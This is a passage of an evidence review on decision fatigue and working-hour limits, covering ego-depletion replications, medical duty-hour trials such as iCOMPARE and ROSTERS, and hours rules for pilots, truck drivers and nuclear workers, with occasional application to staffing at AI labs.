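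Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues reported a larger test in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021). Thirty-six laboratories tested 3,531 people, each laboratory using one of two procedures. The average effect was 0.06, again small enough to be due to chance. The data were four times as likely if depletion had no effect as if it had the moderate effect its supporters expected. When Vohs and colleagues included the volunteers they had excluded under their own rules, the effect rose to 0.08, and it was larger among people who said they felt more tired. Englert and Bertrams maintain that the test is inconclusive. But Vohs had good reason to choose procedures that would work, so her result is hard to dismiss as the work of sceptics.

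These experiments undermine the theory that Danziger and colleagues used to explain the judges' decisions. They don't rule out an effect from a full day of decisions, because a laboratory task is much shorter than a day in court. A judge could also become hungry, bored or less willing to make an effort without using up any mental resource.

### Doctors and nurses late in the day

Many of the positive results come from medicine. Linder and colleagues reported in 2014 that doctors prescribed antibiotics more often later in a clinic session. Prescribing an antibiotic is often easier than refusing one, because a doctor who refuses may have to explain why to a disappointed patient. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, similarly class antibiotics, opioids and benzodiazepines (a type of sedative) as drugs that take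 less effort to prescribe and that doctors often overprescribe.

Other studies found that doctors did less as the day went on. At one orthopaedic clinic, surgeons scheduled an operation for about 40% of the patients they saw first in a half-day shift and about 20% of those they saw last. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, point out that researchers seldom know beforehand which way decision fatigue should push a decision, but can easily explain either result afterwards. If writing more prescriptions and scheduling fewer operations both count as evidence, the theory is hard to refute. Morning and afternoon patients may also differ, since nobody assigns appointment times at random.

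Andersson's team, which included a researcher from the orthopaedic study, therefore designed a stricter test. They used records from a Swedish telephone service where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care on a five-point scale. They developed their method on one set of calls, then registered their predictions and rules before getting access to a second set of 231,076 calls to 174 nurses. They predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, the safe choice, and would more often give their usual rating for the type of complaint.

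The best comparison came from the early afternoon, when shifts overlapped. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about four. Both groups took calls from the same queue, and neither could choose its patients. This comparison used only 9,648 of the calls, so the evidence is weaker than the total number of calls suggests, but it is much closer to an experiment than the parole data.

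The morning nurses behaved almost exactly like the fresh nurses. Their odds of choosing their usual rating were 7% higher and their urgency ratings were 0.05 standard deviations higher, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance. A separate comparison of calls just before and just after breaks found slight differences in the opposite direction from the prediction.

Andersson and colleagues conclude that in each of their four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one. These ratios probably overstate their case, because they depend on how large an effect one expects beforehand. The researchers treated shifts of several points on the five-point scale as plausible, which makes any small effect look like none. If one instead expects effects of around 0.2 standard deviations, the size they had designed the study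 to detect, the urgency ratings in the overlap are about equally likely with or without an effect.

The range of estimates suggests that a morning's work raised the nurses' ratings by no more than about 0.15 of a point, which is too small to matter much even if the effect is real.

In the same records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. Clinics close in the evening, and people who call at midnight probably have more serious problems than those who call in the morning, so a researcher who measured fatigue by time of day could easily have mistaken this rise for decision fatigue. Many of the studies that found decision fatigue rely on time of day or the order of appointments.

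The researchers did not measure how tired the nurses felt or whether their ratings were correct. If tired nurses made more mistakes in both directions, the average rating could have stayed the same. Decision-support software also guided the nurses through each call. Someone at an AI lab who sorts alerts or reads test transcripts has a fairly similar job, so the result is mildly reassuring about an ordinary shift with breaks. It is weak evidence about the fifth week of a launch, because the study compared ratings made a few hours apart on a normal working day.

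### Surgeons after a night's work

Surgeons who are called in at night and operate again in the morning have lost sleep, regardless of how many decisions they have made. Govindarajan and colleagues (2015) and Sun and colleagues (2022) studied daytime operations by surgeons who had worked the night before, and neither group found clear harm to patients, although laboratory experiments suggest that these surgeons would have more lapses of attention.

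Skill may explain part of this, because an experienced surgeon has performed the same operation many times. Operating also keeps the surgeon active, unlike watching a screen for a rare signal. Others in the room, such as the anaesthetist and nurses, may have slept and can notice a mistake or ask a question.

Surgeons can also avoid operating when they feel unfit. A surgeon who has been up all night may postpone a difficult case or ask a colleague to take it. The operations left in the records would then be the easier ones, performed by less tired surgeons. The studies would therefore show that a system in which tired surgeons can step aside is safe, not that operating while tired is safe.

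The measures could also miss real harm. Hospital records show which surgeons worked at night, but generally not how long they slept before or afterwards. Deaths and serious complications are fairly rare and depend heavily on how ill the patient was. If 2% of patients normally died after an operation and tiredness raised this to 2.2%, researchers would need about 80,000 operations in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A slower operation or a clumsy stitch that a colleague corrected would not appear in the death rate.

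Judges have fewer of these protections. An Israeli parole judge, for example, decides alone after any advice from the board. Meier and colleagues cite a study by Cho, Barnes and Guanara (2017), who used the change to daylight saving time to argue that sleepy judges rule more harshly. People lose at most an hour of sleep to the clock change, and losing an hour a night made no difference in one of the gambling experiments, so a large effect would be surprising.

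The surgical results apply better to an AI lab's release decisions than to its alarms, because a responder cannot postpone an alarm the way a surgeon can postpone an operation. The results apply to release decisions only if the committee is willing to wait.

### Executives and financial analysts

No field study in this area observes the leaders of AI labs, so company executives and the analysts who follow them are probably the closest substitute. Chen, Demers and Lev (2018) studied mood on earnings calls, the telephone conferences in which executives of listed companies present their latest results and answer analysts' questions. According to Meier and colleagues' summary of the study, mood declined through the day among both executives and analysts.

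The link between later earnings calls and gloomier language is only a correlation. Companies choose when to hold their calls, and those with awkward results may prefer a late slot, which would make afternoon calls gloomier even if everyone were fresh. Researchers can adjust for the results a company reports, but not for everything its executives know. Comparing people in different time zones on the same call would help, because they hear the same news at different local times. Even then, a gloomier tone would not show that executives make worse decisions later in the day, since one who sounds less enthusiastic might be more realistic about a product's dangers.

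Analysts' forecasts are better evidence about judgment than parole rulings, because researchers can later compare them with the company's actual profits. Andersson and colleagues cite several studies in which forecasts became less accurate over a working day or after a run of hard decisions, and analysts relied more on shortcuts such as round numbers. But analysts mostly choose the order of their work. They may start with the companies they consider most important and spend less time on the rest, which would make later forecasts worse even without fatigue.

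*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* attributes poor decisions by credit officers at a bank to decision fatigue. The bank's software assigned cases in sequence, so officers could not leave the hard ones until last. The researchers also checked whether loans from some times of day were riskier than others. This evidence answers the main objection to the parole study better than the parole data can. However, credit officers decide many similar cases in a day, whereas a lab's leaders may decide on one release in a month.

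The hour of a release meeting probably matters less than what people have read beforehand. A lab can still easily move the meeting from late afternoon to mid-morning, so weak evidence may be enough to justify the change. But delaying a launch because the committee has already made twenty other decisions that day would need much better evidence than these studies provide.

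## Limits on the working hours of trainee doctors

A senior surgeon who has been up all night can often postpone a difficult operation. Trainee doctors have less say because they work to a roster, and American rosters long kept them in hospital for 24 hours or more at a time. Regulators have responded with duty-hour limits, which cap how long a person may work in a shift or a week. Researchers have randomly assigned individual doctors, hospital units and whole training programmes to different rosters or rules. These trials are probably the best evidence on whether an organisation becomes safer when its tired staff work less.

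In the United States, a doctor in specialist training is a resident, and a first-year resident is also called an intern. Residents do much of the daily work on hospital wards, supervised by senior doctors.

### From Libby Zion to the 16-hour cap

Libby Zion died in New York in 1984, aged 18. Her father, the writer Sidney Zion, blamed overworked interns and residents. Official and civil proceedings produced conflicting evidence about her death. The usual explanation today is that pethidine, a painkiller, reacted with phenelzine, an antidepressant she was already taking. A rested doctor who didn't know of the interaction could also have given her pethidine, so the case is weak evidence about fatigue. The case still led New York State to limit residents to about 80 hours a week.

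The rest of the country followed in July 2003, when the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits American training programmes, limited residents to 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks. Residents could work 24 hours at a stretch, plus up to six more for certain duties. The weekly limit is generous, yet it equals the low end of the range that the Wall Street Journal reported for top researchers and executives at AI labs.

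Limits in Europe, New Zealand and some Canadian provinces are much lower than in the United States, according to *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, the protocol for one of the American trials. Japan's limit is close to the American one. *Impact of Japan's 2024 Physician Work Style Reform on Pediatricians' Working Hours* (2025) reports that since April 2024, residents there may work up to 1,860 hours of overtime a year. Added to a regular 40 hours, that averages about 76 hours a week.

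In 2008 the US National Academy of Medicine recommended that no resident work more than 16 hours without sleep. The Council adopted this limit in 2011 for interns only, then dropped it in 2017 and let them work 24 to 28 hours again. Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025), in *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, attribute the reversal to evidence that the cap had disrupted teams, increased handovers and made scheduling too rigid. *Changes in operative and in-hospital outcome of proximal femoral fractures* (2026) also mentions staff shortages.

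### Interns in two Boston intensive care units

The strongest evidence for shorter shifts came from a single hospital. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) compared two rosters at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Each intern worked three weeks on each roster, one in the medical intensive care unit and the other in the coronary unit, and the researchers randomly chose which roster went with which unit.

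Three interns shared the work on the traditional roster. Each stayed overnight every third night, worked up to 34 hours at a stretch and had 77 to 81 scheduled hours a week. Four interns shared the work on the new roster, and each worked at most about 16 hours at a stretch and had 60 to 63 scheduled hours a week. Doctors followed the interns day and night to record suspected errors, and nurses checked the patients' charts. Two reviewers who did not know which roster an intern was on then judged each incident.

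Interns made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional roster and 100 on the new one. (A patient-day is one patient in the unit for one day, and a serious error is one that harms a patient or easily could.) Serious diagnostic errors were 5.6 times as common on the traditional roster, but there were only 27 of them in the trial, so that ratio is very uncertain. *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education*, a 2023 review, mistakenly gives the 5.6-fold difference as the increase in all medical errors.

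*Effect of Reducing Interns' Weekly Work Hours on Sleep and Attentional Failures* (Lockley, Cronin and colleagues, 2004) reports that on the new roster the interns worked nearly 20 hours less a week, slept nearly an hour more a day and had fewer lapses of attention. This supports the idea that fatigue caused some of the extra errors. But the doctors who followed the interns knew which roster each intern was on, and may have watched the tired ones more suspiciously.

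The evidence that patients came to less harm is weaker. Interns' errors injured 20.9 patients per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional roster and 16.5 on the new one, a difference that could be due to chance. The rates of preventable injury from errors by all staff were 38.6 and 38.5. Landrigan and colleagues' trial was too small to settle the question, with only an 11% chance of detecting a real change of a quarter in the rate of injuries from interns' errors.

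By adding a fourth intern to the roster, the hospital reduced each intern's hours without reducing the total. Three interns working about 79 hours a week supply about 237 hours, and four working about 62 supply about 248.

### Strict and flexible rules across the country

A national rule also applies to hospitals that don't add a fourth intern. Two larger trials compared the 2011 limits with more flexible rules by randomly assigning whole training programmes to one or the other.

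FIRST (Flexibility in Duty Hour Requirements for Surgical Trainees), published in 2016, found that surgical patients were about equally likely to die or have serious complications whether or not the programme had to limit interns' shifts. The Council removed its cap the next year. Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020), in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, object that most first-year surgical residents spend only a minority of their time in the operating room. A tired intern who is mostly on the ward may have little effect on how an operation goes.

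According to Daitch and colleagues, surgical residents under flexible rules were less satisfied with their rest than the other residents and felt that the schedule harmed their time away from the hospital. But the two groups did not differ significantly in morale, job satisfaction or whether they thought fatigue affected safety.

The second trial, iCOMPARE, covered 63 internal medicine programmes in the 2015–16 academic year. Half kept the 2011 rules, while the others had no limit on shift length and no required time off between shifts. Both groups kept the 80-hour week. The main outcome was the share of patients on Medicare, the public insurance mostly for people over 65, who died within 30 days.

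| Rules | Deaths within 30 days, year before | Deaths within 30 days, trial year |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 12.7% | 12.2% |
| Flexible | 12.6% | 12.5% |

The death rate fell by about 0.4 percentage points more under the strict rules, which could easily be chance. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the flexible rules if they could rule out a difference of more than one percentage point, and the upper limit of their estimate was 0.93. The result rules out a large harm, but the flexible rules could still have caused several extra deaths per 1,000 patients. For long hospital stays and readmissions within 30 days, the researchers could not rule out a difference as large as the maximum they had set.

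The iCOMPARE team also used wrist monitors to measure the sleep of 398 interns for two weeks. Interns slept 6.85 hours a day under flexible rules and 7.03 under strict ones, a difference of about ten minutes. According to Long's *Do Longer Shifts Affect Residents' Sleep or Patient Safety?*, the averages were close because interns under flexible rules slept over an hour less when they were on call, then caught up on their days off. Interns in both groups were less alert during and after long shifts.

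The two-week average is therefore a poor guide to how tired an intern is at five in the morning on call. It reflects chronic sleep restriction, which the flexible rules hardly changed, more than the effect of a single bad night. On a short version of the psychomotor vigilance test, interns under flexible rules had slightly fewer lapses on average, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out that they had noticeably more.

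*Flexible duty-hour policies associated with higher dissatisfaction among interns* (I.M. Matters, 2018) reports that under flexible rules, interns were more often dissatisfied with their training and well-being, while programme directors were less often dissatisfied with the education they could offer.

### Objections to the two trials

Some researchers reply that these trials barely tested fatigue, because both groups could work up to 80 hours a week. *The Recovery Deficit* (2025), which presents a simulation of doctors' performance, argues that both groups in iCOMPARE were short of sleep, and puts residents' average sleep at six hours a day.

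The objection is somewhat overstated, because the iCOMPARE interns slept about seven hours a day and were probably less impaired than the laboratory volunteers who were limited to six hours in bed a night for two weeks. But one group of interns slept only ten minutes less than the other, so the trial can't show much about the effects of lost sleep. The flexible rules also allowed long shifts without requiring them, and Landrigan and colleagues point out that neither trial told programmes how to replace long shifts.

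FIRST and iCOMPARE are much better evidence about the 16-hour cap itself. A regulator can only write a rule and leave hospitals to apply it, and in these trials the cap made little difference to patient deaths. A rule that forced interns to sleep more might have had a larger effect.

In 2015 the consumer group Public Citizen and the American Medical Student Association complained to US regulators that the trials were exposing trainees and patients to known risks, such as trainees crashing their cars after a long shift, without their informed consent. When researchers assign a whole programme to a set of rules, an intern who objects cannot easily opt out.

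In the researchers' defence, more senior residents were already working such shifts legally, and interns had done so until 2011. The title of an article in FIRST Trial's *Publications* also calls external validity, meaning whether results hold outside the trial, an ethical consideration in such research. The concern is presumably that a trial limited to willing interns could mislead regulators about everyone else. The objection is strongest on crashes, because interns bore that risk and neither trial's main outcome counted it.

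### Six children's intensive care units

ROSTERS, a larger version of Landrigan's Boston trial, ran from 2013 to 2017 in six American intensive care units for children. The residents were in their second year or later, so the changing rules for interns did not affect them. Each unit spent eight months on a traditional roster, with shifts of 24 hours or more, and eight months on a roster of day and night shifts no longer than 16 hours, in random order.

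The short-shift roster made residents less tired. They worked 61.9 hours a week instead of 68.4, and slept less than four hours on 9% of days instead of 25%. They also did better on tests of alertness.

But their rate of serious errors rose from 79.0 to 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days, an increase of 23%. After adjusting for differences between hospitals and periods, Landrigan and colleagues put the increase at 53%. Errors by all staff in the units rose by a similar proportion. As in Boston, the observers knew which roster the residents were on, but wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result because the researchers had expected shorter shifts to help.

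The average combines very different results from the six hospitals. At one hospital, residents made fewer than a quarter as many serious errors on short shifts, and at two there was no clear difference. Errors rose by half at the fourth hospital, more than doubled at the fifth and rose almost sixfold at the sixth. Differences this large suggest that the hospitals ran the new roster differently, or that their observers differed in how reliably they recorded errors.

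The new roster also gave each resident more patients, 8.8 on average instead of 6.7. Landrigan and colleagues cite evidence that patients may be less safe when an intensive care doctor looks after more than seven a day. Errors rose only at the three hospitals with the heaviest loads on the old roster, and fell only at the hospital with the lightest load.

Shorter hours explain only part of the 31% increase in patients per resident. The same residents each worked 10% less and the units were about 7% busier, which by a rough calculation accounts for an increase of 18%. The rest presumably came from the new rosters, which the researchers let each hospital design. In the 2004 trial, the researchers had added an intern to prevent such an increase.

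The evidence that short shifts would have reduced errors if the hospitals had hired more doctors is fragile. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers* comes close to this conclusion in its title, but the result depends on how the researchers adjusted for patient load. When they treated load as a number, errors were 46% lower on short shifts. When they sorted the loads into four groups, errors were 26% lower, and with three groups they were 32% higher.

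The result is weak evidence because it changes direction when the groups change. The researchers had only one average workload for each hospital on each roster, twelve figures in all, and the adjustment had to separate the effect of workload from all the other differences between the six hospitals. Workload is still the most plausible explanation because it fits both the pattern across hospitals and the better result in Boston.

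### Hours, sleep and crashes

Trials that changed doctors' rosters shortened their working week. National limits have reduced hours less reliably, partly because hospitals and doctors don't always follow them. *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education* describes a US study of children's doctors that found no significant change in the hours they worked or slept after limits came in. Switzerland introduced a 50-hour week for residents in 2005, but a study a year later found that hospitals could not keep to it. Some residents also work more hours than they record.

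Where hours did fall, doctors slept more, though they used only part of the free time for sleep.

| Trial | Weekly hours on the longer and shorter rosters | Extra sleep per day with shorter shifts | Result for patients with shorter shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 2004 | 77–81 and 60–63 (scheduled) | Nearly 1 hour | Fewer serious errors by interns |
| iCOMPARE, 2019 | Up to 80 for both groups | About 10 minutes | Similar death rate |
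| ROSTERS, 2020 | 68.4 and 61.9 | 33 minutes | More serious errors |

Interns in Boston spent about a third of the time they gained sleeping. In ROSTERS, the share was nearly 60%. Errors in ROSTERS increased even though trainees slept half an hour more a day, so sleep alone cannot explain how safe the patients were.

Shorter shifts probably made the doctors themselves safer. An earlier study by Laura Barger and colleagues had linked long shifts to more car crashes and near misses among interns, according to *Learning Out of Hours* (2026), a review of junior doctors' work at night and at weekends. Daitch and colleagues summarise a study by Weaver and colleagues, which found that after the 2011 cap, first-year residents' crashes fell by 24%, lapses of attention by 18%, and injuries from needles and other sharp instruments by over 40%.

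This was a comparison over time rather than a trial, and cars and needles may also have become safer. But the evidence on crashes fits the sleep experiments, because driving home from a night shift takes constant attention and there is usually no colleague in the car to notice a lapse. Hopkins and Secrest (2019) note that patient safety has been an influential argument for duty-hour limits, but fewer crashes would be a good reason for limits even if patients gained nothing.

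### Deaths and complications

Studies of whole states and countries have found mixed effects of the limits on patients. *Does our sleep debt affect patients' safety?* reports that after New York introduced its limits, deaths and lengths of stay did not change but complications became more common. Studies of the 2003 limits mostly found either no change in deaths or fewer deaths.

In a review of this research, Daitch and colleagues found 108 studies, eight of them randomised trials, and pooled 25 that counted deaths within 30 days. Shorter shifts were associated with 11% lower odds of death, and shifts of 16 hours or less with 16% lower odds. This is the most favourable recent result for limits, and their abstract describes it as a significant reduction in deaths.

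The review probably overstates the benefit. Most of its studies compared patients before and after a reform, and hospital survival improves over time for many other reasons. The review could not adjust for this because it used only unadjusted published figures. Without the studies that covered more than five years, the benefit disappeared outside surgery. In the two randomised trials that counted deaths, the risk of death was 2% higher with shorter shifts, which is consistent with no effect.

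The 16% figure is also hard to reconcile with iCOMPARE. If 12.5% of patients die under flexible rules, cutting the odds by 16% would bring that down to 10.7%, a difference of 1.8 percentage points. iCOMPARE ruled out a difference of more than about half that size. Programmes with flexible rules didn't have to use long shifts, which could explain some of the discrepancy, but improvements in medicine over the years more likely explain most of it.

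Results for errors and complications are no more consistent. A British study found fewer errors among doctors working up to 48 hours a week than among those working up to 56. A trial of 12-, 16- and 24-hour shifts in intensive care found no difference in harm to patients, according to *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, which French specialists published in 2025. Daitch and colleagues pooled other studies and found no clear effect on complications in either surgery or general medicine.

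*Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* (2006) surveyed 2,737 American interns, who reported more fatigue-related errors in months with more 24-hour shifts. But the interns decided for themselves which errors were due to fatigue. An intern who has just worked five such shifts is more likely to blame the same mistake on tiredness than one who has slept well.

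Duty-hour limits have not clearly reduced patient deaths, and the national rules do not seem to have raised them much either. Shorter shifts may prevent serious errors if the hospital adds enough staff, but the direct evidence for this comes mainly from two units in one hospital.

### Why patients may not benefit when their doctors sleep more

Shorter shifts require more handovers. Covering a patient for a week takes seven handovers with 24-hour shifts and 14 with 12-hour shifts, and details can get lost at each one. Another study from New York found more complications when a patient's usual resident was off duty and a colleague was covering. *Does our sleep debt affect patients' safety?* suggests that a tired resident who knows the patient may give better care than a rested one who does not. Low staffing could also explain the complications, because colleagues mostly provide cover at night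 and at weekends, when hospitals have fewer staff.

Handovers caused problems even in the successful Boston trial. The researchers designed a handover form and scheduled an hour's overlap each evening, but the interns never fully adopted the form and some teams handed over badly. Interns on the night shift often didn't know the history of patients admitted that day. The researchers had earlier considered using a night float, a doctor who works nights so that others can sleep, but rejected the idea partly because such doctors often know the patients less well.

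In ROSTERS, residents handed over more patients each evening at all six hospitals, but errors increased at only three. More handovers are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the increase in errors. Hospitals can also improve handovers, but training cannot reduce a doctor's need for sleep.

Compressing the same work into fewer hours is probably a bigger problem. A doctor with 31% more patients has less time for each, will be interrupted more often, and may put off checking a test result until it is too late. Extra sleep helps with lapses of attention but doesn't give the doctor more time for each patient. In 2008 the National Academy recommended adequate staffing along with shorter shifts, but the Council's 2011 cap came with no firm limits on workload and no money for more doctors.

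Colleagues also catch many of the mistakes that tired doctors make. In Boston, they caught just over half of the interns' serious errors before the errors reached a patient. A senior resident stopped an intern who was about to drain fluid from the wrong side of a patient's chest, and a nurse caught an order for ten times the right dose of a drug. Because colleagues catch so many errors, a large change in interns' errors may produce only a small change in injuries and an even smaller one in deaths.

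As in the studies of surgeons, the death rate therefore shows whether the hospital as a whole keeps tired doctors' errors from killing patients, not how much fatigue impairs the doctors. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* (2014) similarly recommends distinguishing errors without consequences from deaths and actual harm. The nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors who catch errors also get tired, and the Boston trial left the senior residents' long shifts unchanged.

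### If an AI lab limited its hours

A lab that capped its evaluators' hours but kept the launch date would risk repeating the result of ROSTERS unless it also hired more evaluators. OpenAI would have had to do this in 2024 to keep its GPT-4o testers rested without delaying the launch. The extra evaluators would have to take over investigations halfway through, which may be harder at a lab than in a hospital, because doctors share standard training, while few people know how a particular unreleased model behaves.

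The case for a cap on hours is stronger for on-call responders, because they may have fewer colleagues to catch their mistakes. An intern's wrong order in Boston usually had to get past a nurse or pharmacist. OpenAI took another look at its on-call staff's June 2026 advice only after a second alarm. A cap would be hardest to apply to the executives who approve releases, because a lab can't add a second chief executive the way Brigham added a fourth intern.

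Daitch and colleagues recommend testing future limits by having hospitals adopt them one after another in random order, so that researchers can separate the effect of the rule from general improvement. A lab with a dozen on-call or evaluation teams could introduce a cap the same way. It would have too few teams to detect a modest benefit, but within a few months it could find out whether people were sleeping more and keeping to the cap, and how many more alerts each person had to handle.

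## Hours rules for pilots, truck drivers and nuclear operators

American limits on trainee doctors' hours mostly cap the length of a shift and leave the rest to hospitals. Regulators of three other industries went further. Pilots have shorter limits at night, a device records truck drivers' hours, and a nuclear plant must check a worker for fatigue in person before allowing extra overtime.

| Workers | Main limit in the United States | Enforcement | Effect on accidents |
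|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots | 9 to 14 hours on duty, depending on start time and number of flights | Airlines must plan legal rosters, and pilots must declare that they are fit | Unknown, because crashes are so rare |
| Truck drivers | 11 hours' driving within a 14-hour window | A device connected to the engine | No clear fall |
| Nuclear plant staff | 16 hours in any 24, and 72 in any 7 days | Employers keep records, justify exceptions and report them every year | Unknown |

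### Pilots

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air plane crashed on its approach to Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The captain had responded to a stall warning by pulling the nose up instead of lowering it. He had slept in an airport crew room, and the first officer had travelled across the country overnight to get to work. Investigators concluded that fatigue had probably impaired both pilots, but could not determine how much it contributed to the crash.

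Congress then ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to write new fatigue rules, which took effect for passenger airlines in January 2014. The eCFR's *Table B to Part 117*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, gives the longest time a crew without relief pilots may be on duty. These are some of its limits, in hours:

| Start of duty | One flight | Four flights | Seven or more flights |
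|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 3:59 a.m. | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 5:00 to 5:59 a.m. | 12 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 7:00 to 11:59 a.m. | 14 | 13 | 11.5 |
| 5:00 to 9:59 p.m. | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| 11:00 to 11:59 p.m. | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The start time is the hour in the time zone the pilot's body has adjusted to. A pilot who has adjusted to New York and starts work in California at 5 a.m. gets the limit for 8 a.m. The limits fall as the number of flights rises, because each flight adds a take-off and landing.

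*Part 117* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires pilots to have at least ten hours of rest before going on duty, including a chance to sleep for eight hours without interruption. Pilots must also state that they are fit before they fly, and an airline may not let a pilot who reports being too tired continue. This default is fail-safe because the plane stays on the ground until both pilots have declared themselves fit. But it relies on pilots' own sense of how tired they are, which is unreliable after weeks of short nights.

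The rules also can't make anyone sleep. Pilots commute in their own time, so the duty limits would not have prevented the Colgan first officer's overnight journey.

Cargo airlines may adopt the new rules but don't have to. The FAA calculated that including them would cost more than it was worth, largely because a cargo crash kills few people. But a tired cargo pilot is no less likely to crash than a tired passenger pilot, and cargo airlines do much of their flying at night. Those that don't adopt the new rules follow older limits, which mainly restrict hours in the air. On international flights, for example, the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) allows an airline to schedule a crew of one or two pilots to fly up to eight hours in any 24 without a rest in between, regardless of the time of day.

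In August 2013 a UPS cargo plane crashed before dawn near the airport in Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots. Investigators listed fatigue as a contributing factor, partly because the first officer had not used the available time off to sleep.

### Fatigue risk management systems

An airline may exceed the limits if it has a fatigue risk management system that the FAA accepts as at least equally safe. Suppose it wants to run a night flight that would keep the crew on duty an hour too long. It would go through four steps:

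1. Predict. A computer model estimates how alert the pilots will be at landing, based on when they can sleep, how long they will have been awake and the state of their body clock.
2. Measure. Some pilots on the route wear wrist monitors that record their sleep, and take a reaction test shortly before descent.
3. Report. Pilots tell the airline when they were too tired, without fear of punishment.
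4. Adjust. If the results are worse than on a flight within the limits, the airline moves the departure, lengthens the rest beforehand or adds a pilot. Then it measures again.

Such a system can catch schedules that are legal but exhausting, which a fixed limit would miss. But a model predicts the alertness of an average person, and some people cope with lost sleep much worse than others. Fatigue reports are also ambiguous, since a doubling could mean that pilots are more tired or that they have begun to trust the airline enough to report honestly.

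Fatal airline crashes are too rare to show whether the new hours rules for pilots work. The passenger airlines covered by the rules had none in the almost five years between the Colgan accident and the day the rules took effect, so the number could not fall any further. If these airlines normally had one fatal crash every five years and the rules prevented half of them, researchers would need more than 200 years of records both before and after the change to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Airlines therefore have to rely on measures such as sleep, reaction times and minor errors, and assume that improving these prevents crashes.

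An AI lab would have the same difficulty, since it should have few serious incidents to count. It could still measure how long responders take to understand a practice alarm at different hours of the night.

### Truck drivers

Trucks crash far more often than airliners, so researchers have more crashes to study. Federal rules have limited interstate truckers' hours since 1937. *'Data Driven' Review*, about a book by the sociologist Karen Levy, notes that for as long as the limits have existed, drivers, employers and customers have got around them when money was at stake. Drivers could do this easily because they kept their own logs on paper. *Electronic log mandate is finally on the books* (2016), from the insurers' road safety institute IIHS, describes a campaign of more than 29 years to replace these logs with automatic recorders.

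Most trucks have needed an electronic logging device, which records when the truck moves, since 18 December 2017. The limits on hours did not change, but the Department of Transportation expected better compliance with them to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) tested this expectation in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*. They used four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes from January 2017 to September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. Eight large companies that had installed the devices years earlier were the comparison group. If small companies changed after the deadline and these eight did not, the mandate was a likely cause.

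Compliance with the hours rules clearly improved under the electronic logging device (ELD) mandate. Companies with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations. The researchers write in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* that the worst violations fell by about 36% at first and by more than half once inspectors enforced the mandate strictly. But single-truck companies also had 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely. Crashes among small companies did not fall and may have risen.

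When an employer or regulator starts to monitor one kind of rule-breaking, people may do less of it and more of another kind that nobody monitors. Scott and colleagues call this offense displacement.

A limit on hours can make people hurry. Most long-distance truck drivers earn by the mile. They may drive for 11 hours, but only within 14 hours of starting work, including time spent waiting for a customer to load the truck. Suppose a driver has to cover 550 miles, which takes ten hours at 55 miles per hour. If loading takes two hours and the driver stops for half an hour, there is an hour and a half to spare. If loading takes five hours, only eight and a half remain for driving, and the driver has to average 65 miles per hour to arrive in time. A driver with a paper log could hide the delay by writing down a later start, but one with an electronic log has to either stop short and lose money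 or drive faster.

Levy told Truckers News that many drivers see these delays and low pay, neither of which logging devices address, as the industry's real problems (*New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*).

The evidence that compliance improved is much stronger than the evidence about crashes. Andrew Balthrop said in the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds* that unsafe driving "likely caused an increase in accidents". That goes further than the data support, because the data cover less than nine months after the deadline. Freight prices were also unusually high in 2018, which gave small operators another reason to hurry. Large companies tend to work under longer contracts and may have been less affected, so they are an imperfect comparison.

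A benefit of the size the government expected would also have been almost impossible to detect. American police record more than 400,000 crashes involving large trucks a year, and the 1,844 the government expected to prevent are less than half a percent of that total. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reports that the government can't confirm an improvement in safety, which is unsurprising if the benefit was that small. The study rules out a large safety benefit, but the mandate could still have prevented some crashes caused by fatigue while speeding caused others.

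### Nuclear plant staff

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear plants, published guidelines on working hours in 1982 but could not enforce them. Lochbaum (2017) recounts in *Managing Nuclear Worker Fatigue* that staff at one Midwestern plant worked more than 50,000 hours of overtime in a single year. In 1999 Barry Quigley, who worked at a nuclear plant, asked the NRC for binding limits, and it adopted them in 2008.

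The eCFR's *§ 26.205 Work hours* limits the nuclear plant workers it covers to 16 hours of work in any 24 hours, 26 in any 48 hours, and 72 in any seven days. Workers must normally have ten hours off between shifts and a break of at least 34 hours in any nine days. They must also either have a minimum number of days off or average no more than 54 hours a week over a period of up to six weeks. The rules on days off are looser for the first 60 days of an outage, when a reactor shuts down for refuelling or repairs. The limits do not apply during a declared emergency.

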